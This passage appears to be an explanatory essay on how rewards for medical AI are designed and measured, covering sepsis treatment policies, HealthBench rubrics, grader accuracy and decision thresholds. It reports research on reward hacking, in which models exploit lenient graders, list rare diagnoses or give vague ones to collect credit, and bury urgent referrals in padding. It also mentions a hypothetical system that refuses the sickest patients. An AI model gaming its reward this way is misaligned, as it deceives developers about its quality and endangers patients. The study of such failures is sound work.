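Φ (phi) is a score for each state, such as the negative of the lactate level, and is set to zero when the stay ends. Over a whole stay, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the patient's condition at the start. The extra rewards therefore give the software feedback at every step without changing which policy is best under the survival reward alone.

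Survival itself can be a poor reward if the system influences which patients are counted. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that lowers deaths in intensive care by refusing to admit the sickest people.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may then add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on data from 3,608 patients to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure.

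The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of 10,217 patients from other hospitals, while their doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When doctors' decisions agreed with the policy, the odds of death were 0.81 times as high as when they did not (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

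Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) criticise the reward in *ABC’S of AI*. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose, and these small rewards can accumulate over many hours. Counting only these two terms and ignoring discounting, a patient whose dose fell in 25 hours before they died would score 5, while one whose dose fell in three hours and who then recovered would score 3. Vasopressin also raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so starting it tends to earn points whether or not the patient benefits. Murray and colleagues cite trials in which drugs of this type reduced the need for other vasopressors, but the estimated effect on deaths was small and uncertain (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).

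The 0.81 is based on deaths alone, so a badly weighted reward can't have inflated it directly, but it is fragile for other reasons. The association was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either might be such a factor. The simple rules that the policy outperformed were also weak comparisons. One called for vasopressin only after the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, whereas guidelines suggest adding it at 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

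*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial in which thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The policy generally advises starting earlier, and the trial tests whether that helps, but it doesn't test the policy itself. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals could adopt it without AI, and a further trial would have to show that the policy does better than the threshold.

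A proof-of-concept trial published in 2023 used reinforcement learning to control blood glucose in patients with diabetes. Glucose responds to treatment within hours, so the software gets frequent feedback, but glucose is still a surrogate endpoint for patient outcomes.

### Learning the reward from clinicians

Murray and colleagues note that the weights in the vasopressin reward had no empirical basis. One way to get better weights is to show clinicians pairs of patient histories and ask which went better. The software then looks for a reward R that makes their answers as probable as possible, usually assuming that:

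P(clinician prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If 88% of clinicians prefer option A to option B, A's reward should be about 2 points higher. Developers use similar methods to train language models. Ueda and colleagues favour systems that keep learning people's goals through interaction, because goals differ between patients, but their argument is theoretical and not based on a trial of a treatment policy.

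A reward learned from clinicians' comparisons of treatments will contain their habits and shared errors. The reward comes closer to utility if they compare only results, such as survival with kidney failure against survival without it, and patients can answer the same questions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores critical care physicians' choices by the quality that experts assigned to each treatment option on a grid. Training a policy on such ratings would be a form of imitation.

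### Optimising an incomplete proxy

Any practical reward leaves out something that patients care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this must eventually do harm. In their model, the reward counts only some of the attributes people value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible level.

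A hypothetical hospital ward has 100 hours of nursing time a day. It spends x hours on a task that the reward measures, such as responding to sepsis alerts, and y hours on everything else. Utility is √x + √y, so both have diminishing returns.

| Hours on the measured task | Hours on everything else | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

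The reward rises with each row of the table. Patient outcomes improve at first, but by the last row they are worse than at the start. A manager who checked the results at 50 hours would have good evidence that the reward was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is stronger. They prove that utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, which sufficiently diminishing returns ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The ward doesn't meet the second condition, because hours can't go below zero and utility stops falling at 10. The theorem also assumes that the reward never changes and that the software optimizes it to the limit.

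Hospitals fit some of these assumptions. Beds and nurses' time are limited, and neglect can kill. But most hospitals waste some resources, so early improvements may not take any from other care. The AI Clinician could choose only among treatments that doctors already used, doctors can reject advice, and managers can change a target. The theorem doesn't specify when harm begins, so a hospital can't use it to check whether its current system has passed that point. The model also underestimates harm in one respect, because it assumes that more of every rewarded attribute is better. Blood pressure can be too high, so a policy that keeps raising it can hurt patients even if it takes no resources from anything else.

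One remedy is to forbid changes to anything the reward omits. The ward could then spend more time on alerts only if no other care suffered, but somebody would have to monitor all other care. Another is to keep updating the reward so that it favours whatever currently adds the most utility for the resources used. When the ward spends 20 hours on alerts, one more hour adds about 0.11 to utility and loses about 0.06 elsewhere. At 50 hours the gain and the loss are equal, so the ward should stop adding hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates lead to improvement if the software wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. The second condition is hard to meet in medicine, because a hospital that judges a policy by 90-day survival can't detect a mistake for at least three months.

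### Staying close to what clinicians do

Developers can also limit how far a policy departs from current practice. Weisenthal writes this compromise as:

π̃ = arg max Eπ[U(T, X)] − λd(π, π̂)

Here d is the distance between the new policy and π̂, the estimate of what clinicians do. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much utility a given departure from π̂ must add to be justified. When λ is zero, departures carry no penalty, and as λ grows, the policy comes closer to imitating π̂.

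The heart drug example from the start shows the effect. Clinicians gave the drug to 90 of 100 similar patients, although total utility was 92 if everyone took it and 96 if no one did. The table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. Its fourth column assumes that the developer's estimate was backwards, perhaps because of confounding, so the true utility was 96 with the drug and 92 without it. The last column gives the effective sample size for testing the policy on the clinicians' 100 patients.

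| λ | Patients given the drug | Utility if the estimate is right | Utility if it is backwards | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96.0 | 92.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 14% | 95.4 | 92.6 | 14 |
| 2 | 55% | 93.8 | 94.2 | 42 |
| 5 | 80% | 92.8 | 95.2 | 90 |
| Imitation | 90% | 92.4 | 95.6 | 100 |

A large λ protects patients from a developer's mistake and makes the policy easier to test on old records, but it gives up most of the benefit when the clinicians are wrong. No value of λ is best in both cases, so choosing one requires judging how far to trust the estimate. Weisenthal observes that clinicians make this judgment routinely. A doctor in effect sets λ to zero when advising against a statin that most colleagues would prescribe, because the patient wants to avoid side effects at all costs.

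Gottesman and colleagues (2018) recommend policies that are similar to physicians' own and restricted to treatments with enough data to evaluate, which suggests using a larger λ. They also suggest showing doctors several reasonable options instead of one, which leaves more patients with a weight above zero.

Small departures add up over a long stay. At λ = 5, one decision leaves 90% of the effective sample, but 18 such independent decisions would leave only about 16%. At λ = 2, almost nothing would remain. The stroke policy with an effective sample size of 0.21% was trained with conservative Q-learning, which already lowers the estimated value of treatments uncommon in the data. A developer therefore has to check the overlap after training and, if it is too small, increase the penalty or test the policy in a trial.

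## Training medical language models on physicians' judgments

Developers train medical language models mostly on text that people have written and on judgments of which answers are good. They do this because a model can write any answer to any medical question, and usually nobody records what happened to the person who asked. A treatment policy for sepsis, by contrast, picks from a short list of doses, and hospital records show which patients survived.

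### The target at each stage

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model reads a huge collection of text and learns to predict each next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of one). The loss is:

loss = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and P is the probability the model assigned to that word given the words before it. If most cardiology articles from 1985 recommended suppressing extra heartbeats, a model trained on them would lower its loss by predicting that recommendation.

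The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same loss to worked answers, so the model learns to reproduce, word by word, a good answer to each medical question. Weisenthal's imitation problem also arises here, with the model imitating sentences instead of prescriptions.

In the last stage the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more probable. "Better" may mean that a physician preferred one answer to another, or that an answer scored higher on a rubric. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer an advantage:

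advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so.

| Stage | What training increases | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probability of the next word | Whatever the writer wrote |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Probability of a worked answer | The answer a physician or another model gave |
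| Preference training | Probability of the preferred answer | The rater's choice |
| Rubric training | Rubric score | The criteria, as the grader reads them |

The right-hand column does not include patient outcomes. The model learns about them indirectly, from reports of clinical trials in its training data. Kaul and Khurshid object that such summaries are coarse and often hide uncertainty and differences between patients.

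One table lists the training data of 20 medical models. All 16 language models learned from publications, most learned from guidelines, and several learned from real patients' notes or scans. None learned from records of real patients' treatments and what happened to them afterwards. The other four models did, but they learned from sequences of events in health records instead of language. Each of these four had about a billion parameters or fewer, while several of the language models had 70 billion. The table relies on what developers have disclosed, so it could miss private data.

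A drug label can be the wrong source for a question about outcomes, even though it is authoritative. Two sets of test questions, RxQA and TreatmentPC, take their answers mainly from US drug labels, which list the approved uses that a manufacturer may advertise. Labels don't cover unapproved uses, which make up 30% to 80% of prescriptions in some fields, so a use's absence from a label is no evidence that the drug is ineffective for it. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question about a real 28-year-old woman whose repeated pancreatitis stopped after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. Her recovery is weak evidence that the drug works for pancreatitis. When they gave Google's Gemini the label and the checking instructions used for RxQA, it confirmed the wrong answer, that the drug would be ineffective. When they also attached the published case report, it answered "effective, with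 low certainty", but it still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis probably came from alcohol.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to turn physicians' judgment of free-text answers into something software can apply. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of its 5,000 health conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Then 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, and the simulated users include both lay people and health professionals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

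Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. GPT-4.1 reads the answer and decides whether it meets each one. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points. An invented rubric for a parent who writes that their baby has a fever shows the arithmetic:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
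| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how old the baby is | 2 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Advises on fluids | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Score | 13 | 7/13 = 54% | 8/13 = 62% |

A negative criterion might subtract points for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. Answer B scores higher although it leaves out the most important advice. If both answers were in the same GRPO group, training would favour answers like B.

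OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A higher score means meeting more of the criteria that physicians wrote, so a physician whose short reply tells a patient only what they need can lose points for leaving out the other items.

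### How accurate the grader is

OpenAI's case for the grader rests on comparing its verdicts with clinicians' verdicts, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 60,896 clinician verdicts behind this comparison. They found that 91.2% came from examples that exactly two clinicians had judged, which is too few to establish a consensus on any one of them. For the 5,105 examples about factual accuracy, the verdicts were:

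| The two clinicians | GPT-4.1 passed the answer | GPT-4.1 failed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed it | 3,175 | 221 |
| Disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both failed it | 246 | 205 |

All three agreed in 66.2% of cases, so GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%. Even the lower figure assumes that all three were right whenever they agreed.

The grader also leans toward passing answers. When both clinicians found a factual error, GPT-4.1 still passed the answer in 246 of 451 cases, or 55%. When the clinicians disagreed, it passed 83%. If the clinicians who agreed with each other were usually right, a model trained against this grader would often be rewarded for false statements. The clinicians made errors too. They contradicted each other in 1,258 cases, and one of them must have been wrong each time, so at least 12% of their verdicts were wrong.

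### Turning a test into a reward

A developer with a rubric and an automatic grader can use the resulting score as a training reward. But training needs rubrics for thousands of questions, and paying physicians to write them is expensive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a cheaper method, used for both medicine and science. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question based on a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, another model grades answers against these criteria. The reward therefore depends on both models and on whoever wrote the reference answer. According to research cited in *ConRub-Med* (2026), model-written criteria are still worse than those written by experts.

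Physicians' criteria can influence a model even if they aren't part of its training reward. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a network of physicians who review ChatGPT's health answers, identify failures and develop criteria for evaluating new versions. If a company chooses between versions by their scores on these criteria, it selects for whatever raises the scores.

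### Errors that training exploits

A model can raise its reward by finding answers that the grader wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small language model on 12,519 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked whether its answers met them.

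During training, the share of new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Under the weaker grader, the model's score on HealthBench, which was not part of the training, also peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no reason to stop.

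The graders made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it never stated the required point, or when it made a related but different one. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for absent information "vacuous credit" and shows that graders can still give it after researchers delete the relevant passage from an answer. Correcting a single such mistake can change an answer's advantage from positive to negative, in which case training had been encouraging an answer it should have discouraged.

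Diagnostic questions have shorter correct answers, but models can game the grading there too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to their answers in every case, which raised the chance of a match, or gave diagnoses so vague that the grader accepted them for many diseases. The researchers penalised vagueness by not counting an answer if it also matched most of the diagnoses that doctors had considered and rejected in the original case.

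### When the rubric itself is incomplete

More accurate grading doesn't help when the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader against the same model before training. The three checkers chose the trained model's answer for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer for 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

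About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Fewer than 9% depended on whether the answer's statements were true or it avoided a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. HealthBench is more balanced, and the corresponding shares are 76% and 22%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the proportions to see whether the answers improved, so the imbalance is a plausible but unproven cause.

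*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation, that adding up rubric points causes the fault. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness was its score on criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

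The researchers found the problem before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any developer could run this check on a new rubric in a day or so, without patient data.

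To fix this, they sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only when an answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the first two criteria could form one group and the last three another. Answer A would keep its 54%, but B would fall to 6/13, or 46%. An answer also loses a group's points if it commits a failure listed for that group, such as delaying urgent care.

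| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone did not cause the 28-point loss. Grouping the criteria recovered about 11 of those points. The rest of the loss remained partly because points from different groups are still added together, which rewards extra material. In medicine, a single overall score did as well as grouping, which suggests that the gain comes from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

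Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers released with the same rubrics produced the highest appropriateness score in this experiment, 66.3, beating every reward the researchers tried. It also raised coverage by about nine points, but it lowered the model's score on medical exam questions from 65.2 to 59.5. A language model, rather than physicians, graded all the answers for appropriateness. The models were also far smaller than those the public uses, although the same loss appeared when the researchers doubled the size.

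### Criteria that restate guidelines

A rubric could also be complete and correctly graded but add little to what is already published. Kaul and Khurshid checked the criteria in HealthBench Professional against guidelines and similar documents. They used Gemini to search, and people inspected the results.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document has nothing on it | 67 |
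| The document contradicts it | 28 |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| Not about clinical matters | 150 |

Of the 985 clinical criteria, 89% restate a document, a figure Kaul and Khurshid lower to about 86% to allow for errors in the search. Large studies find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians who grade an abstract case defer to documents instead of drawing on what they have learned from patients. However, the two percentages measure different things. A doctor who departs from a guideline out of ignorance or haste would be right to leave that departure out of a rubric.

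Their main example of what guidelines miss is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. She took diltiazem, which slows the heart and can make the feet swell. For the swelling, she took furosemide, which removes fluid. Furosemide lowers potassium, and hers was low, so she also took potassium. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which each new drug treats a side effect of an earlier one. She often missed her medicines, and a scan showed that her heart was pumping less well.

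| Drug | Her physician | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | Stopped it and gave losartan instead | Suggested considering sacubitril-valsartan |
| Furosemide | Lowered the dose | Raised the dose |
| Metoprolol | Switched to a once-daily form | Suggested the same form, but not to reduce her pills |
| New drugs | None | Two more |

OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that cites medical literature, described its plan as guideline-directed. ChatGPT for Clinicians did better. It advised stopping or tapering diltiazem, simplifying the patient's medicines and avoiding a large increase in furosemide, but it did not identify the cascade or suggest a lower dose. The physician's plan worked, but nobody knows how the patient would have done on the other plans, and the drugs that OpenEvidence added do reduce deaths among heart failure patients in general. The case shows a doctor reversing an earlier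 decision, which guidelines seldom cover, but it can't show how often following guidelines does harm.

Other tests of treatment advice also rely mostly on human judgment. Of the 789 evaluations that Kaul and Khurshid reviewed, 88.9% took the right answer from guidelines or human opinion, while 47 used outcomes from ordinary records and four used outcomes from randomised trials. Only 180 of the 789 were reusable tests that focused on treatment, and 16 of those used real outcomes.

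*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether medical tests for AI measure clinical ability. Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A medical test for AI would have it if models that score higher also do better at real clinical work. Alaa and colleagues compared popular medical tests, many of which use licensing exam questions, with real clinical data and found significant gaps. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas a doctor has to find out the facts first.

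### Objections to training on outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train more on patients' records and to test models against randomised trials. But they accept that medical AI also needs empathy, respect for social norms and sound ethics, and that people are "the ultimate arbiters" of these. Survival records can't show whether a model broke bad news kindly. Physicians' ratings are therefore the right label for part of what a model does, although patients may be better judges of kindness.

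One objection is that hospitals won't use a system that departs from guidelines and consensus. Kaul and Khurshid reply that the evidence behind many guidelines is uncertain or disputed, and that AI should help resolve the disputes instead of repeating one side. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it does little to help a doctor who must decide now whether to follow a model's unorthodox advice.

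On privacy, they point out that developers already train on patients' notes and scans, and that treatment effects are facts about groups. Developers can also add random noise during training so that the model reveals almost nothing about any one patient. They concede that most databases are not ready for training large models, and that the same entry can mean different things in different hospitals even though American law requires health records to use standard formats. They expect the change to take years because most of the medical data that developers can easily get is text.

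Trials can also have faults, such as enrolling too few patients, losing patients before the end or admitting only unusually healthy people. Kaul and Khurshid answer that a trial's design is on record, so a model could learn how each fault shifts the results and correct for it. The model would need many trials with similar faults to learn this, and a new drug may have been tested in only one or two.

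### Infertility treatment in Chengdu

When metric scores and physicians' ratings favour different models, a developer needs to know which to trust. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports such a disagreement in a study using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The researchers trained an open medical language model to make five decisions for each patient: the type of infertility, the diagnosis, the procedure, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose.

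They compared four methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the decisions in patients' charts, with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had written in the style of specialists' examples. The other three built on the resulting model. One trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, one used GRPO, and one only added guidelines to the prompt. The GRPO reward was:

reward = 0.2 × type + 0.3 × regimen + 0.2 × dose + 0.3 × procedure

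Each term is 1 if the model's decision matches the chart and 0 if not, except that a dose within 25 units counts as a match and a dose within 50 units scores 0.5. Although the method is reinforcement learning, the reward therefore still trains the model to imitate the decisions in the chart. The table gives the results for 821 patients kept out of training.

| Match with the chart | Fine-tuning | Preference pairs | GRPO | Guidelines in prompt |
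|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| Procedure | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| Drug regimen | 63.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% | 59.4% |
| Diagnosis, at least in part | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Average error in dose (units) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 48.4 |

GRPO had the best average, but it beat fine-tuning by less than half a percentage point across the first three decisions. After Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, its lead on the choice of procedure could be due to chance. Training on the preference pairs for two passes instead of one reduced the match on procedure from 75% to 12%.

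Two specialists then reviewed the fine-tuned and GRPO models' plans for 100 patients without knowing which model wrote which. When choosing the best among these two plans and the one in the patient's chart, they picked the fine-tuned model's in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the chart's in 22.6%. They also rated the fine-tuned model slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and feasibility of treatment (4.21 against 4.09), but neither difference was statistically significant after correction. The GRPO model's plans contained unsupported statements less often (15% against 18.5%).

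Liu and colleagues call this divergence an "alignment paradox" and describe their findings as exploratory. The name overstates the evidence, because the metrics barely separated the two models and the specialists, both members of the research team, gave the same score only 41% of the time. One preferred fine-tuning to GRPO in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%. Specialists may also prefer a model's fully explained plan to a terse chart because of its presentation, even though ChatGPT-4o had drafted an explanation for the chart's plan too.

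This study doesn't show which measure is closer to patient outcomes, because neither includes pregnancies, live births or cases of ovarian hyperstimulation, a dangerous reaction to the drugs. The match with the chart measures how closely a model follows one hospital's habits, and the specialists' ratings measure how convincing a plan looks. The ratings were almost unrelated to the match with the chart. The fine-tuned model's plans scored 4.23 for feasibility when the dose was exactly the charted one and 4.19 when it wasn't. The GRPO model's plans scored 4.07 and 4.10, respectively.

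The hospital could test whether the specialists' ratings predict live births by linking the charts to births. Without knowing the outcomes, specialists would rate the treatment each patient actually received, and the researchers would check whether patients with highly rated treatment had more live births than similar patients with poorly rated treatment. The researchers would have to adjust for age and ovarian reserve, which affect both the choice of treatment and the chance of a birth, and could still miss other differences between the patients. If the ratings did not predict births at all, it would be hard to justify training a model to get high ratings from the specialists.

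### Models that learn from health records

The four models in Kaul and Khurshid's table that train on treatment outcomes treat a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as type 2 diabetes, metformin, high blood sugar, chest pain, hospital admission, stent, discharge. Training works like pretraining on text, except that the model predicts the next event instead of the next word. It can then continue a new patient's history many times, and if a heart attack appears in 8 of 100 continuations, the estimated risk is 8%. Nobody has to write labels or rubrics, and the model also trains on events that no expert thought to ask about.

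Much of this training still teaches the model to imitate doctors, because the events it predicts include prescriptions and test orders. In a record of 300 events that ends with the patient's death, only one prediction concerns the death, while many concern what doctors ordered. The ordinary loss weights all 300 predictions equally.

The order of events also doesn't show what caused what. If a developer inserts a drug into a patient's history to see how the predicted future changes, the model will predict what happened to patients whose doctors chose that drug. The same mistake made asthma look protective in pneumonia. The corrections for past treatment apply here as they do to smaller models, and they still assume that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. Records also leave out most of what patients feel and anything that happens at a hospital outside the database.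 These models can't explain a choice to a patient or ask about a symptom, so a clinic would need to combine one with a language model.

Data is becoming easier to get. Kaul and Khurshid point to CRITICAL, a free collection covering about 400,000 intensive care patients before, during and after their stay. They propose reserving randomised trials for testing. A developer would describe a trial's patients and treatments to the model, ask it to predict the difference in outcomes, and compare the prediction with the published result. A model trained on heart patients' records from before 1989 might have predicted that flecainide saves lives, and that year's trial of the drug would have exposed the error. The test works only if the result wasn't in the model's training data, which rules out most published trials for any model trained on the medical literature.

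## Setting the costs of errors and the clinician's part in the decision

A well-trained model may estimate a patient's chance of pneumonia at 3%, but someone still has to decide whether 3% is high enough to treat. That decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, because a false alarm leads to a needless course of antibiotics and a missed case can lead to death.

Let p be the probability of disease, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving such patients untreated costs p × M on average, and treating them all costs (1 − p) × F. Treating is better when the first cost is larger, which gives:

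treat if p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a risk of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Count each false alarm as one unit of harm. Treating 100 patients with a 3% risk then causes 97 false alarms, or 97 units of harm, while treating none causes three misses, or 297 units. Software that picks the more likely answer effectively uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

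M is how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it, so M is small when treatment hardly helps, even if the disease is dangerous. A published threshold also implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors. Recommending statins above a 10% risk, for example, implies that a missed heart attack or stroke is nine times as bad as a needless prescription. Patients who weigh these harms differently need different thresholds.

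### Net benefit

Once the threshold is set, a developer can use the same costs to score a model. Net benefit counts the sick patients a model flags and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by their relative cost. For n patients and a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / n

At a threshold t of 5%, t/(1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Each model sorts patients into only two groups, flagged and cleared.

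| | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 360 | 900 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 at a 5% threshold | 65.3 | 71.1 | 52.6 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 at a 10% threshold | 60 | 50 | 0 |

Model A has the higher AUC and is better above a threshold of about 7%, but model B is better at 5%. At that threshold, model B has the same net benefit as a test that found 71 of the sick patients and raised no false alarms. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so a clinic can compare models at the thresholds its doctors and patients would accept. The plot also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one, because a model that does worse than either isn't worth using.

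Unlike the AUC, net benefit also depends on calibration. If model B reported every risk at half its true value, the patients it now flags, whose true risk is 20%, would be assigned a risk of 10%. That is below the 15% threshold, so the model would flag nobody, and its net benefit per 1,000 patients would fall from 26.5 to zero.

In the health system with the most false alarms from Epic's updated sepsis model, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. By the same arithmetic, responding to every alert there has a positive net benefit only if missing a case is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm.

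### Costs in the training loss

A developer could instead build the costs into training, so that the model learns from the start that misses are worse. Many do this by giving some cases more weight in the loss:

weighted loss = −w × log(probability given to the correct class)

For a 99-to-1 ratio, the weight w is 99 times as large for scans with pneumonia as for other scans. Developers can instead train the model without weights and adjust its probabilities afterwards. The adjustment multiplies the model's probability q for each class by that class's w, then divides by the sum of w × q over all classes. With two classes, a pneumonia probability of 1% becomes 50%, so picking the more likely class after the adjustment is the same as using a 1% threshold before it.

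Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two approaches. They used 91,324 chest X-rays from the public collection in which chest drains had misled an earlier model, and trained networks to assign each image to one disease or to none. They also trained models on two standard sets of everyday pictures. In each test they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and trained five models with each approach. They scored every model on the weighted loss, and scored its final classifications with the same weights. The table gives the averages.

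| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Classification score, weights in training | Classification score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
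| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every test, models trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss than models trained without weights and adjusted afterwards. For pneumonia, adjusting afterwards lowered the loss by 7%. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted models had a lower loss than the best of the five trained with weights. The adjustment is essential, because pneumonia models trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than those trained with weights.

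### Why the weights backfired

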